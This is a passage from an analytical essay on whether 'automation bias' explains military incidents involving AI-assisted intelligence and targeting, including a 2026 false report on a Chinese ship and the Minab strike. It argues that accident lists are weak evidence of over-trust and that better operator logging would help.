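*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an intelligence report that circulated across the American military that spring. The report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI in preparing it and had misidentified the cargo. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, and military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. Keating quotes a description of the report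 as "entirely false", and one source thought the incident "almost started a war". CNN's account rests on four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Keating writes that this "would appear to be a textbook example" of automation bias. It may be, but he also notes that outsiders don't know how the analyst used AI. If a language model invented the cargo and the analyst believed it, that would clearly be automation bias. It is less clear if the software translated a shipping document correctly and the analyst misread the translation, or if she doubted the answer and passed it on with a caveat that someone later removed.

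The commanders who sent the planes relied on an intelligence report that they may not have known AI had helped write. If they did not know, a survey that morning could have found that they deeply distrusted AI, and they would have been just as likely to respond as they did. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident while seeing less of the source.

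### How the definitions classify the same event

Each definition leads an investigator to a different question about an incident. The columns below take calibrated, predictability-based and values-based trust in that order.

| Incident | Did trust match accuracy? | Could users have foreseen the failure? | What was the system for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Unclear; too low only if the crew disbelieved correct data | Partly; reading the altitude trend was known to take effort | Defending a fleet, in this case near civilian air routes |
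| Patriot | Probably too high for warnings about missiles | Yes, by the Army, from its exercises; less clearly by the crews | Stopping missiles, in a sky full of friendly aircraft |
| Lavender | Possibly matched, if officers knew of the 10 per cent | The rate, yes; the particular errors, no | Finding suspected militants, by a definition that changed |
| Minab | Unknown; no accuracy figure for sites with old files | Yes, for anyone who saw the alerts | Ranking targets, or checking them too, depending on the user |
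| Chinese ship | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

In the Minab case, whether trust was well calibrated depends on what counts as "the system". If the system is only Maven's software, it may have worked correctly, because it recommended a site that the records listed as military. If it also includes the database, it failed badly. An officer could therefore have well-calibrated trust in the software but poorly calibrated trust in the list on her screen, and a questionnaire about "Maven" would not separate the two.

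An overall accuracy figure would not help much either. Suppose the records were correct for 990 of the 1,000 first-day targets. That is 99 per cent, but if all ten errors were among 50 sites with ten-year-old files, the records were wrong for one in five of those sites. An officer who knew this pattern would have set those 50 aside, just as the analyst overrules System A at night. The alerts gave roughly this kind of information, so on a predictability-based account the main failure at Minab was that people did not act on it.

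The values-based account draws attention to what planners think Maven is designed to do. Two planners can be equally confident that it works well but disagree about whether it only ranks targets by military importance or also protects schools. The one who mistakenly thinks it protects schools will see no need to verify the targets, while the other will expect somebody else to verify them. No published report establishes what Central Command's staff believed about this, though it should be fairly easy to ask them.

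### Why a bad outcome looks like over-trust

Mackiewicz lists seven cases in which he says automation or AI contributed to civilian harm, and concludes that such errors arise when people trust tools "beyond their validated reliability thresholds". He gives no measure of anyone's trust, and official findings contradict some of his descriptions of the cases.

He attributes the 2015 American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people, to incorrect coordinates from the aircraft's targeting system. The US military's investigation found that the system first directed the crew to an empty field. They then looked for a building that matched a verbal description and chose the hospital. When the system later pointed to the right building, the crew relied on it too little and kept to the description. He blames faulty automated cues for the 2021 Kabul drone strike, which killed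 ten civilians, whereas the Air Force inspector general's review attributed it to confirmation bias and poor communication.

Even an accurate list of accidents would be poor evidence of over-trust. Suppose 20 of 100 targeting teams trust their software too much and approve a wrong strike in 4 of every 100 decisions. The other 80 teams have calibrated trust and do so in 1 of every 100. After every team has made 100 decisions, each group has approved 80 wrong strikes. An investigator who inferred over-trust from every wrong strike would be wrong half the time, even though over-trust quadruples the risk.

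Accident reports also leave out the cases in which nothing went wrong, which are needed for comparison. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, draw lessons for armed forces from crashes of cars with automated driving, and cite research finding that the drivers in all such accidents had failed to monitor the system effectively. Many drivers who arrive safely may also pay little attention, so the finding doesn't show how much inattention raises the risk. The paper's better evidence is video of drivers asleep at the wheel, because it records what people did before anything went wrong. In its other main example, the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, the pilots were struggling against the software. Christianson and colleagues recognise that the misplaced trust in that case was that of Boeing and its regulator.

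Loose terms make the inference easier. Klare describes automation bias as "increased reliance" on AI targeting systems, but increased reliance is good when the advice is right. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call it "habituated compliance", which would at least be testable, though only over many decisions and not from a single strike. They also cite research in which people accept automated recommendations 60 to 80 per cent of the time even when these are wrong, far more often than the cadets or the public did in the aircraft task. That rate would be alarming in a targeting cell, but it would not explain why people accepted the advice.

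### Relying on a system without trusting it

A hypothetical targeting officer believes that one in ten of her older files is wrong. She has orders to deliver 50 targets by dawn and time to check only ten. She checks the ten targets that could shoot back, finds the files correct, and passes on the other 40 unchecked, expecting about four to be mistakes. If four are, her trust in the files was perfectly calibrated. But if investigators find that one of the four was a school, they will probably write that she trusted the system too much.

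Training her to recognise automation bias would not help, because she already knows how often the files are wrong. She needs more time, more colleagues, or permission to deliver 20 targets instead of 50. CNN's account of Minab, which describes pressure for targets and overridden alerts, is closer to her situation than to the textbook case of an operator who believes a machine. Bloomberg's account is closer to the textbook case. If an armed force accepts the wrong account, it will spend money on a remedy that doesn't address the problem.

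Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, and Amodei had made the same general point about the use of AI. If they are right, a person approved the strike, but that does not show whether the person believed the recommendation, had time to doubt it or felt free to refuse. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

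Better records would help separate these explanations. Software of this kind could log which recommendations users opened, how long they spent on each, whether an alert was on the screen and which targets they rejected. If a team rejected a third of the sites with old files but approved the school, general over-trust is an unlikely explanation. If it rejected none of 1,000, over-trust is possible, but so is an order to approve everything. Investigators would still have to ask what the staff had expected. They would get more honest answers by choosing 50 targets from that day, both right and wrong, and asking the staff how sure they had been of each before revealing which were mistakes. This would work only for targets whose outcome the staff did not already know, so it is too late to ask about the school.
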